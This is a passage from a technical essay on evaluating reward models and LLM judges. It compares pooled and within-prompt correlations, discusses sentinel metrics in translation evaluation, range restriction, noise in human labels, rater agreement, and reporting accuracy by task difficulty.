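The reference labels are probably not human ratings. Landesberg describes them as stored scores from an earlier evaluation but does not say who or what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used the same five kinds of response to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with reference scores from GPT-5. If the 2026 study used the same scores, it measures agreement with GPT-5.

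The judge's identity is also unclear. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge, but GPT-5 would probably agree better than this with its own earlier scores. In a separate test on 40 prompts, also scoring responses one at a time, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8%. The judge in the 2025 study was GPT-4.1-nano, a far cheaper model. When Landesberg compared GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 pooled and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main results, so the main scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, although this is only an inference. The split between pooled and within-prompt correlation is valid for either judge, but it would be unwise to quote 21% as GPT-5's recovery.

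#### Adding bad responses, and trying other judges

When Landesberg put the deliberately bad responses back, pooled r rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Pairwise accuracy, with ties dropped, rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. The judge was no better at comparing the other four responses, but it was right on 98.2% of the pairs that included a bad response, which raised the overall figures. Removing differences between prompts does not prevent this kind of inflation, because every prompt has its own bad response.

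Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts, without the bad responses.

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Pooled r is higher than within-prompt r for every judge, so it overstates how well each judge compares responses to the same prompt. It still puts the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while within-prompt r swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Pooled r would therefore have identified the best judge here, but five judges are too few to show that this holds generally. GPT-5.2's large lead may also partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5, if GPT-5 produced the labels.

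Pooled r can also rise without any improvement in selection. Landesberg rescaled each judge's scores with an increasing function fitted to the labels. This raised pooled r by an average of 23%, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. An increasing function can't reverse the order of two responses, so it can't correct a wrong choice.

The gap between pooled and within-prompt r was smaller on data where prompts differed less. Landesberg used 512 mathematics problems from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, with right answers labelled 1 and wrong ones 0. If p is the share of right responses to a problem, the label variance is the variance of p across problems (the between-prompt part) plus the average of p(1 − p) (the within-prompt part). The between-prompt part was only 30% of the total. Pooled r was 0.38, within-prompt r was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%.

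Another test was closer to how developers use best-of-N selection. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. Pooled r was 0.70, but within-prompt r was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure is very uncertain.

#### Comparing responses in pairs

An LLM judge that sees two responses together can state a preference even if it would give both the same score. Landesberg tested this kind of judging on 7,000 pairs, 500 of which included a deliberately bad response, and the judge could still declare a tie.

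| | Scored one at a time | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, ties counted half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the labels favoured one response. When given both responses together, the judge chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. If the separate scores came from a weaker model, part of this improvement is due to the stronger judge.

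The advantage disappeared when Landesberg tested full best-of-four selection, in which the judge compares all six pairs for each prompt. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with pairwise comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts), and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring. These samples are small, but they give no reason to assume that success with two responses carries over to four.

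#### Limits of the study

Landesberg acknowledges that the main test used one judge with coarse scores, that the test with fresh samples was small, and that the reference labels only approximate true quality. The study covers selection by a fixed judge and includes no reinforcement learning, so its remarks about RLHF are an analogy.

Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes useful at a within-prompt r of about 0.4, which corresponds to a recovery of roughly 50% in this setting. This estimate is rough, since by the same calculation an r of 0.17 corresponds to a recovery of 25%, but the main judge had an r of 0.27 and a recovery of only 21%.

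### Sentinel metrics

Research on machine translation provides a more direct test of pooling. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained "sentinel metrics" to predict human ratings from only the source text, only a human reference translation, or only the translation being rated. The source-only sentinel can't distinguish between translations of the same text.

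A metric that does not see the translation can still have a positive pooled correlation, because difficult texts tend to receive worse translations and the metric can predict part of the rating by recognising those texts. The table shows results for English to German from the 2024 WMT competition, as reported in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. BLEU is an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. The next subsection explains the measure in the last column.

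| Metric | Pooled r | r averaged over source texts | Pairwise difference r |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.443 |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 | 0.381 | 0.322 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.223 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 | 0 | 0 |
| CometKiwi | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.288 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.151 |

The source-only sentinel has a higher pooled r than both BLEU and CometKiwi, a neural metric trained to estimate translation quality. It ranks at the bottom when correlations are averaged over source texts.

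Perrella and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2023 competition. For Chinese to English, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth by pooled r and third when r was averaged over systems, but joint last when r was averaged over source texts. Averaging over systems fails for the same reason as pooling, because each system's r still compares translations of different texts. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors, ranked seventh, ninth and joint first by the same three methods. Perrella and colleagues suspect that it did badly under the first two because it was not trained on human ratings and so had less chance to learn which texts are difficult.

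They also suspect that leading trained metrics rely partly on the difficulty of the text. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the best metrics in the 2023 competition, had a pooled correlation of 0.75 with the source-only sentinel and 0.65 with the human ratings. It almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect. The high correlation with the sentinel is not conclusive, because the two metrics share much of their design and training data.

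A reward model could raise its pooled correlation in the same way, by scoring all answers to recipe requests above all attempted proofs. The pooled correlation of a prompt-only scorer shows how much correlation this can produce on a given dataset. If it is 0.30, a pooled r of 0.35 is little evidence that a reward model can judge responses.

The early WMT competitions avoided the problem because annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, and only those translations were compared. Later competitions collected a separate score for each translation, which made pooling possible. WMT used pooling in 2021, all three segment-level methods in 2022, and pooling again in 2023. Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping translations by source text.

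### Correlating pairwise differences

A weakness of averaging r over prompts is that it gives every prompt equal weight, however little its responses differ. Suppose people score three responses to one prompt 1, 4 and 7, and the model scores them 1, 2 and 3. For a second prompt, people give 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and the model gives 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The two values of r are 1 and −1, so their average is 0, even though the model misorders only responses that people rated almost equally.

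*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes a measure called Pairwise Difference Pearson to address this:

1. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, subtract one human score from the other, and do the same with the model scores.
2. Include each pair in both directions, so that the result doesn't depend on which response comes first.
3. Put the differences from all prompts in one list and compute a single Pearson's r between the human and model differences.

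In the two-prompt example, the result is 0.99 because the larger differences have the most influence. The measure never compares responses to different prompts, so the source-only sentinel scores 0. The ordinary pooled r does compare them. The paper proves that Pearson's r between two lists of scores equals Pearson's r between all their pairwise differences, and most pairs in a pooled list are responses to different prompts.

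Pairwise Difference Pearson is closely related to the within-prompt r in Landesberg's study. For a prompt with N responses, the sum over all ordered pairs of the difference in human scores times the difference in model scores is 2N times the sum over responses of the product of the two scores' deviations from their prompt averages. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the factor 2N cancels and the two measures are identical. Otherwise, the pairwise version gives more weight to prompts with more responses.

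*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* supports the proposal by treating repeated human annotations as if they came from automatic metrics. A good measure should rank them above real automatic metrics. On English-German data from 2023, Pairwise Difference Pearson ranked two further rounds of annotation first and second, while calibrated tie-aware accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. The paper also tests how quickly artificial noise in the human scores degrades each measure. Pairwise Difference Pearson and pooled r were the most robust to random noise in individual scores. Shifting all scores for a source text by the same random amount lowered only pooled r.

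The measure is sensitive to extreme scores. One badly misjudged response can change the result for the whole dataset, whereas averaging over prompts limits the effect to one prompt. The measure also assumes that raters spread their scores to a similar extent. If one rater uses the full scale and another uses only its upper half, the prompts rated by the first will have more influence.

For best-of-N selection, giving more weight to prompts with large quality differences usually makes sense, because a wrong choice loses more quality on those prompts. This weighting is less suitable if the large differences come from a few broken responses that any reward model would score low. Averaging tau or r over prompts is then a useful check, provided the average covers the same prompts for every model.

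### When agreement between prompts matters

Rejection sampling requires a reward model to compare responses to different prompts if developers keep the highest-scoring responses overall. The model must score a good recipe above a poor proof, and pooled correlation measures whether it does. There may be only one response per prompt, which leaves within-prompt correlation undefined. Perrella and colleagues concede that pooling is the only one of the three segment-level methods that tests whether a metric can measure absolute quality.

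Pooling is valid only if the human scores are comparable across prompts. Pairwise choices and rankings made within each prompt aren't, since the best response to one prompt may be worse than the worst response to another. Grades are comparable if raters apply the same standard to every prompt. If they grade proofs more harshly than recipes, a high pooled correlation may partly reflect that the reward model has learned to score proofs lower too.

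Landesberg also defends pooled measures for comparing whole systems. His argument is most convincing when the systems answered different prompts, for example when two chatbots served different users, because a reward model then has to separate the quality of the answers from the difficulty of the questions. If all systems answered the same prompts, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt shifts all the system averages equally and can't change their ranking. The correlation between system averages is then the better test. In the three-prompt example, pooled rho was 0.8 although the model ranked the systems backwards.

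A judge that is poor at selection can still be useful for ranking systems, because random errors average out over many prompts. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano to rank their five systems, and its uncorrected average scores put 90.9% of system pairs in the same order as GPT-5's scores. When Landesberg later used the same model to select individual responses, with labels from GPT-5.2, recovery was only 2%. The ranking task was fairly easy, however, because four of the ten system pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system.

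Correct rankings don't guarantee correct absolute scores either. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted the judge's scores to match GPT-5's on a sample of ordinary responses. The adjusted scores ranked the unhelpful system last but still overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who keeps every response above a fixed score could therefore keep many bad ones, even if the judge ranks the systems correctly.

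Pooling also has statistical support. Gao and colleagues compared all four methods on 30 datasets, using the same tests that favoured Pearson's r over rho and tau. Pooling was best at distinguishing between automatic metrics and ranked them most consistently across random halves of the data. Averaging over prompts came second, averaging over systems third, and correlating system averages last. The last result is unsurprising, because each dataset had only 5 to 16 systems.

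These tests measure how precisely a method separates metrics, but not whether it separates them by the right ability. A metric that recognises difficult texts will do so in both halves of a dataset, so pooling can rank it highly and consistently even if it can't tell a good translation from a bad one. On a set of news summaries, Gao and colleagues found that the choice of grouping method changed the rankings of metrics more than the choice between Pearson's r, rho and tau.

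## Measuring when responses are close in quality and raters disagree

As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt often become closer in quality. A reward model's agreement with human ratings then falls, even if nothing about the reward model has changed. As in Wen and colleagues' noise example, let each model score be true quality plus a random error, here with a standard deviation of 1 for good and bad responses alike. If true quality has a standard deviation of s, then

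r = s / √(s² + 1)

and the arcsine formula converts r into pairwise accuracy.

| Spread of true quality, s | r | Pairwise accuracy | Average gain in quality from best-of-four selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

Statisticians call this fall in correlation "range restriction". The last column shows that good selection also gains less when the range is narrow. At a spread of 0.5, even perfect selection from four responses would gain only 0.51.

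A low correlation may therefore reflect a narrow range of responses rather than a poor reward model. Suppose one team tests the model above on responses with a spread of 0.5 and reports an r of 0.45. Another team tests a model with a larger error, with a standard deviation of 1.5, on responses with a spread of 2 and reports an r of 0.80. On the first team's responses, the second model's r would be only 0.32.

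A high correlation may come from including very bad responses, which almost any reward model can recognise, as in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena study.

### Correcting for a narrow range

Range restriction is an old problem in research on exams and hiring. A university can compare exam results with later performance only for the students it admitted, who all did fairly well in the exam. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who described as a "time-honoured fallacy" the habit of judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed. The usual remedy is a formula known as Thorndike Case 2, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives as

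R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, and R is the estimated correlation in the full group. The standard deviations of the variable used for selection are s in the narrow group and S in the full group. In the example above, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5 lowered r to 0.447. With S/s = 4, the formula gives 1.79/2, or 0.89, which is the original correlation.

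The formula assumes that the two variables are linearly related, that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and that selection depended only on the variable whose spread we measure. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones, even when some assumptions fail. But Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that selection on a single measured variable is rare in practice.

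This matters for reward models because a narrow range usually comes from using a stronger policy rather than from selecting responses by their human scores. Human scores also contain rater error. Suppose the rater and model errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between human and model scores is then 0.80 at a true spread of 2 and 0.20 at a true spread of 0.5. The true spread falls by a factor of four, but the spread of the human scores only halves, from 2.24 to 1.12, because the rater error stays the same. Putting 0.20 and a ratio of 2 into the formula gives 0.38, less than half the correct value of 0.80.

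A corrected correlation can help compare two reward models tested on different ranges, but it doesn't measure performance on close responses. Burt's fallacy concerns exams that have to sort all the applicants, so the relevant correlation is the one for the full group. A reward model that selects among a strong policy's responses is used only on the narrow group. In the first example, its accuracy on that group is 0.65, while the corrected r of 0.89 applies to the easier task of ranking the full group.

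One can also use the formula in reverse, to predict performance on responses of similar quality from a test on responses of varied quality. This assumes that the model's errors are no larger among good responses than among the rest, which can only be checked by testing on good responses.

### Evidence from summaries and translations

*Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) tested whether automatic summarization metrics still agree with each other when the summaries are good. Researchers had chosen these metrics using human ratings from competitions in 2008 and 2009, whose summaries were mediocre by later standards. Peyrard used a search algorithm to generate 160,523 summaries that ranged from random to nearly the highest possible score on each of five metrics. For the top range, he kept summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least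 one metric, which left about 102 per topic.

The metrics largely stopped agreeing in the top range. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-WE also gives credit for words with similar meanings. The average tau between the two was 0.77 over the whole range, 0.64 on the summaries from the competitions and 0.02 in the top range. Peyrard argued that a narrow range did not cause the drop, because the top range covered 38% of the full scoring range, slightly more than the 35% covered by the competition summaries.

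Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They divided the full range into three bands of equal width and computed tau within each. On the same competition topics, the tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, was 0.66 overall but 0.24 in the bottom band, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. The metrics disagreed within each narrow band, whether the summaries were good or bad. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which behaved almost identically, kept a tau above 0.8 in every band, as expected if narrowing the range does little harm when errors are small.

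Bhandari and colleagues have the better explanation, although they averaged only statistically significant values of tau, which probably makes agreement within the bands look too high. Peyrard's rule for the top range also makes disagreement more likely, because it keeps summaries that only one metric scores highly and discards those that all metrics score low. He also found that, as summaries improve, fewer of the alternatives that one metric scores higher are scored higher by all of them. Bhandari and colleagues found the same decline when they replaced the scores with random numbers. Both studies compare metrics only with each other in these ranges, so neither shows which metrics people would agree with.

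Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, compared automatic metrics with human ratings of English-German translations from the 2023 WMT competition. They calculated Spearman's rho for each source text and averaged the results, first using all the texts and then only those whose translations were all high-quality, meaning that experts had marked no major errors. To rule out an effect of sample size, they also drew random samples of the full data that were the same size as the smaller set.

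| Metric | Average rho, all translations | Average rho, high-quality translations |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| BLEU | 0.303 | 0.146 |

Every metric tested did worse on the high-quality translations. A narrower range of quality with the same amount of metric error can explain a fall, but not why the top three metrics, which were almost equal on the full set of translations, differed so much on the high-quality ones. One possible reason is that many good translations have the same human score, and GEMBA-MQM predicts ties better than most metrics do. However, it often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where people did. A test on outputs of varied quality can therefore fail to identify the best metric for outputs that are close in quality.

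### Tests of reward models since 2025

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, tested rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model writes for a prompt. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets. For 1,000 prompts, they took pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B and from its weaker base version, and compared the rubrics' preferences with GPT-4.1's.

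| Rubric | Agreement on the weaker model's pairs | Agreement on the stronger model's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 67.9% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of very good responses | 66.7% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs of very good responses | 68.9% | 49.2% |

Ties count as errors, so the values below 50% don't mean that the rubrics do worse than chance. Two good responses are more likely to tie because they are more likely to meet the same criteria. If 30% of the stronger model's pairs tied, giving half credit for ties would raise its 40.3% to 55.3%. Refining the rubrics with very good responses helped most on the stronger model's pairs, probably in part by breaking ties. In one medical example, two responses tied until the rubric gained a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met. The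 test has no human labels, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so agreement with people could be quite different.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) gives qualitative examples in which some reward models failed to identify high quality in literary writing, complex reasoning or specialised technical material.

When responses are equally good, the correct judgment is a tie. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, where six of the eight candidate answers are correct. One reward model, Skywork V1, scores Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles. It scores Jack Sock, who didn't, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

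Viswanathan and colleagues measure two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than a chosen margin. Specificity is the share of equal pairs in which the scores differ by no more than that margin. In this example, with a margin of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% but a specificity of 25%.

When no margin is used, a model can have perfect discriminative ability and still score equal responses differently. For example, if true quality takes whole-number values and the model's error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, a better response always scores higher, but two equal responses almost never get the same score. In this example, a margin of ε between 0 and 1 gives a discriminative ability of 1 − ε²/2 between neighbouring quality levels and a specificity of ε(2 − ε). Their average is highest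 at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 0.78 and specificity is 0.89.

To reduce the problem, Viswanathan and colleagues score each response repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network. They use the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is, then use that uncertainty to group responses with similar scores and give each group a single reward. On the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, this raised specificity but modestly reduced discriminative ability.

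### Errors in the human labels

Close responses are hard for people to judge too. Suppose a human label names the better response with probability c, the reward model picks it with probability a, and their errors are independent. The two agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

measured agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

| | Perfect model (a = 1) | a = 0.9 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
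| c = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| c = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

If c is the probability that a label is correct, label errors multiply the difference in accuracy between two models by 2c − 1. At c = 0.60, a true difference of 20 percentage points becomes 4, and detecting it takes at least 25 times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

The value of c depends on both the pair and the rater. Shejole and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the quality gap between the two responses by the rater's reliability, β. A reliable rater has a β of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who deliberately chooses the worse response has −1. A reliable rater is right 95% of the time when the quality gap is 3, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. For the same two gaps, a rater with a β of 0.5 is right 82% and 52% of the time.

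If each rater picks the better response with probability c and all errors are independent, a model can agree with a rater's labels on at most a fraction c of pairs. Two raters agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², because they can both be right or both be wrong. At c = 0.75, two raters agree on 62.5% of pairs, so a model that agrees with the labels on 70% exceeds the agreement between raters but still misjudges one pair in ten. A model can exceed c if it shares the raters' mistakes, for instance because it learned from the same people's choices to favour long responses.

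### How often people agree

In *TaP* (2025), which uses language models to generate preference data, annotators compared responses to 300 prompts and could choose a tie. They agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, above the 60–75% that the paper gives for comparison. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabelled pairs without help from language models and matched the original human labels 76% to 81% of the time.

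Agreement on close pairs can be much lower than these averages. If raters always agree on half the pairs and agree on 60% of the others, the average is 80%. On the harder half, c is about 0.72, assuming two options and independent errors.

The human baseline also depends on who the raters are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from crowdworkers and language models with those of the human coders in 14 published papers. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers averaged 0.199 and language models 0.329. The task was classifying texts, not choosing between responses, but the result shows that a model can look good when it is compared with weak raters.

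*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends splitting results by how much the raters agree. Its clearest example uses MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares alpha among the raters with alpha between the raters' majority answer and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority answer.

| Items | Among people | People and model |
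|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All raters agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At least 80% agree, but not all (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than 80% agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the model seems to agree with people as much as they agree with each other, but it still makes mistakes on items that people find clear. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in preferences between chatbot responses. Disagreement between raters can make a model look better than it is. For example, if two raters choose opposite responses, their agreement is 0, but a coin toss must match one of them, so its average agreement with them is 50%.

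The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model on clear items, because human agreement on them is 1.00 by construction, but it favours the model on unclear items, because majority votes are less noisy than individual ratings. It is fairer to hold out one rater and compare both that rater and the reward model with the majority of the others. If the held-out rater matches the majority on 58% of close pairs and the reward model on 57%, those pairs are little evidence that the model is worse than a person.

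Agreement among LLM judges can also help identify unclear pairs. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three LLM judges chose between corrected sentences, and four people then assessed 100 of the pairs. When the people reached a consensus, the LLM label matched it on 77.4% of pairs where the judges were unanimous and 57.9% where they split. The people also agreed with each other more on the unanimous pairs. But LLM judges may share a bias, so their unanimity can't replace repeated human ratings.

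### Accuracy by size of the quality gap

Accuracy is more informative when reported by the size of the difference between the two responses' human scores. In the constant-error model, the probability of ordering a pair correctly depends only on the quality gap between its responses, so it doesn't change with the spread of quality in the test set. The next table shows this probability and the reward model's agreement with a single rater whose errors are independent and just as large.

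| Gap in true quality | Model orders the pair correctly | Model agrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Meta's report on its early open chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), gives accuracy by strength of preference. Raters marked how much better the chosen response was, and the team tested separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. These are the results on the helpfulness data, in percent:

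| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

The two models differ by 16 points on the clearest pairs but by only 2.5 on the closest. Raters also agreed less on close pairs, so label errors probably account for part of the decline in accuracy. Average accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. If the four groups made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a test set, in the order shown, the helpfulness model would score 70.2%. If those shares were reversed, it would score 61.7%. Developers can use such a breakdown to estimate accuracy for the mix of pairs their own policy produces.

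The Llama 2 team argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise telling the best responses apart, because reinforcement learning gives the highest-scoring responses the most weight. The two views overlap, since giving a very bad response a top score is an error both on a clear pair and among the highest scores. Accuracy grouped only by the gap in human score doesn't show how often this happens, because two good responses can have the same gap as two bad ones. Also sorting pairs by their average human score, in bands of equal width as Bhandari and colleagues recommend, helps separate these cases.

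Accuracy doesn't always rise with the gap in quality. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a robot's progress from camera images and compared its scores with rewards computed by formula, so there was no rater noise. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was above 80% for gaps between 0.06 and 0.7 but fell for larger ones, probably because the reward can change sharply when an object slips from the gripper, while the images look almost the same. Reward models for text may have a similar problem with a proof that contains one fatal error.

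Many datasets record only which response a rater preferred, so pairs can't be sorted by the size of the quality gap. Frick and colleagues report accuracy separately on a subset of votes between similar responses. The share of raters who choose each response can also roughly measure the gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses how quickly raters choose, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences, and compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one annotator. Whatever the measure, the ratings used to sort the pairs should not also supply the labels, because a large observed gap is partly due to chance, and the same chance would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

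### Adding raters, and lasting differences of preference

Collecting more ratings per close pair reduces noise, but slowly. If each rater is right with probability 0.60 and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time with three raters and 68% with five. The measured difference between reward models with true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 then rises from 4 points with one rater to about 7 with five. If the only aim is to find out which of two reward models is better, it is more useful to spread the same number of ratings over more pairs, with one rater each. Estimating the probability that a rater is right, or finding the pairs on which people disagree, requires repeated ratings.

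Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference, so it won't disappear with more raters. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a brief email and 40% always prefer a detailed one. A single rating favours the brief email 60% of the time, as it would if everyone preferred the brief email but each rating were correct with probability c = 0.60. With enough raters, the majority label will almost always be the brief email. A reward model that always picks the brief email then scores nearly 100%, even though its choice is wrong for 40% of users.

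Asking the same raters again helps distinguish noise from lasting preferences. If the disagreement is noise, a rater repeats their own choice only 52% of the time, assuming the errors on the two occasions are independent. If it reflects lasting preferences, they repeat it every time. Real data will usually fall in between. The second round should come some time later, because raters may remember their earlier answers.

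*Skywork-Reward-V2* raises the question of whether one reward model can represent such varied preferences, and describes some as "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". Viswanathan and colleagues regard preferences that arise from personal context as an artefact of rating, so they would often treat the two emails as equally good. That makes sense when a policy has no information about the user, but it discards useful information when the user's taste is known.

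For questions of taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the full distributions of human and model ratings instead of majority labels. Most reward models give only one score per response, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted share of votes. If 60% of people prefer the brief email, a score difference of about 0.4 in its favor predicts that share correctly, while a difference of 3 predicts 95%. Pairwise accuracy against the majority label would be the same in both cases.

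## Reporting easy and hard tasks separately

Pairwise accuracy compares only responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't inflate it as they can a pooled correlation. But evaluators usually report one average over all prompts, and if most of those are easy, the average depends little on the hard ones. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test come from easy tasks and 20% from hard ones. A reward model that orders 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard pairs correctly has a total accuracy of

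0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87

Suppose 80% of a test's pairs are easy and 20% are hard. A model that ranks 95% of the easy pairs correctly but only 45% of the hard ones, worse than a coin toss, still scores 85% overall. A model could reach 90% by ranking every easy pair correctly and guessing at random on the hard ones.

The total can also put two models in the wrong order for a given use.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average over pairs | Average of the two groups |
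|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 50% | 87.6% | 73.5% |
| Model B | 93% | 65% | 87.4% | 79.0% |

A has the higher average accuracy over pairs if hard pairs make up less than 21% of the test. A developer who needs a reward model for hard tasks should still choose B, since A does no better than chance on them.

Averaging the accuracies on easy and hard pairs gives hard pairs half the weight, which is right only if half of the comparisons in actual use are hard. If 60% are hard, A's expected accuracy is 68.8% and B's is 76.2%.

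Averaging over pairs can give hard prompts less weight than their share of the prompts. If a policy gets four of eight responses to a prompt right, the prompt supplies 16 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response. If it gets only one right, the prompt supplies seven pairs, and if it gets none right, the prompt drops out. Averaging within each prompt first gives the remaining prompts equal weight, but still leaves out those without a correct response.

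### Defining difficulty in advance

The most common measure of difficulty is how often other models solve a task. Using many models makes the estimate depend less on any one model's weaknesses. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem from each of 15 language models, then divided the problems into four equal groups by average success rate. For half of its 250 hard-to-verify problems, *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) chose ones that a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved less than 5% of the time and that human experts also considered difficult. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, to results from thousands of language models.

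Human success rates serve the same purpose where they exist, and some datasets come with difficulty labels, such as the five levels of MATH's competition problems. Another option is to record how long an expert needs for a task. The time needed to check a response is probably more relevant than the time to write one, because some tasks are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying.

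*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that several reasonable measures of difficulty, some based on people and some on models, disagreed about which data was hardest. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) defined a text's difficulty for a translator as the quality rating of that translator's version. The average tau-b between the difficulty rankings for human translators and for four automatic systems was 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 between the systems themselves. Noise in the ratings lowers all these values, but the tasks that are hard for language models are not always the ones that are hard for people.

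If nobody has attempted the tasks yet, evaluators can estimate difficulty from the prompt. In the translation study, the best model trained to do this reached an average tau-b of 0.182, where the upper limit for any method that gives each text a single difficulty score was 0.224. Text length alone reached 0.121, while two LLM judges asked what level of proficiency each translation required reached only 0.07 to 0.10. This result may not apply to mathematics or coding, but it is a reason to test an LLM's difficulty labels before relying on them.

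Difficulty groups should not depend on the errors of the reward model under test. Suppose a model gets 130 of 1,000 pairs wrong at random. If an evaluator defines the hard group as those 130 pairs plus 70 others, the model's accuracy is 35% on hard pairs and 100% on easy ones, even though its errors are unrelated to difficulty. A second model with the same total accuracy but independent errors would score about 87% on both groups and look far better on hard pairs.

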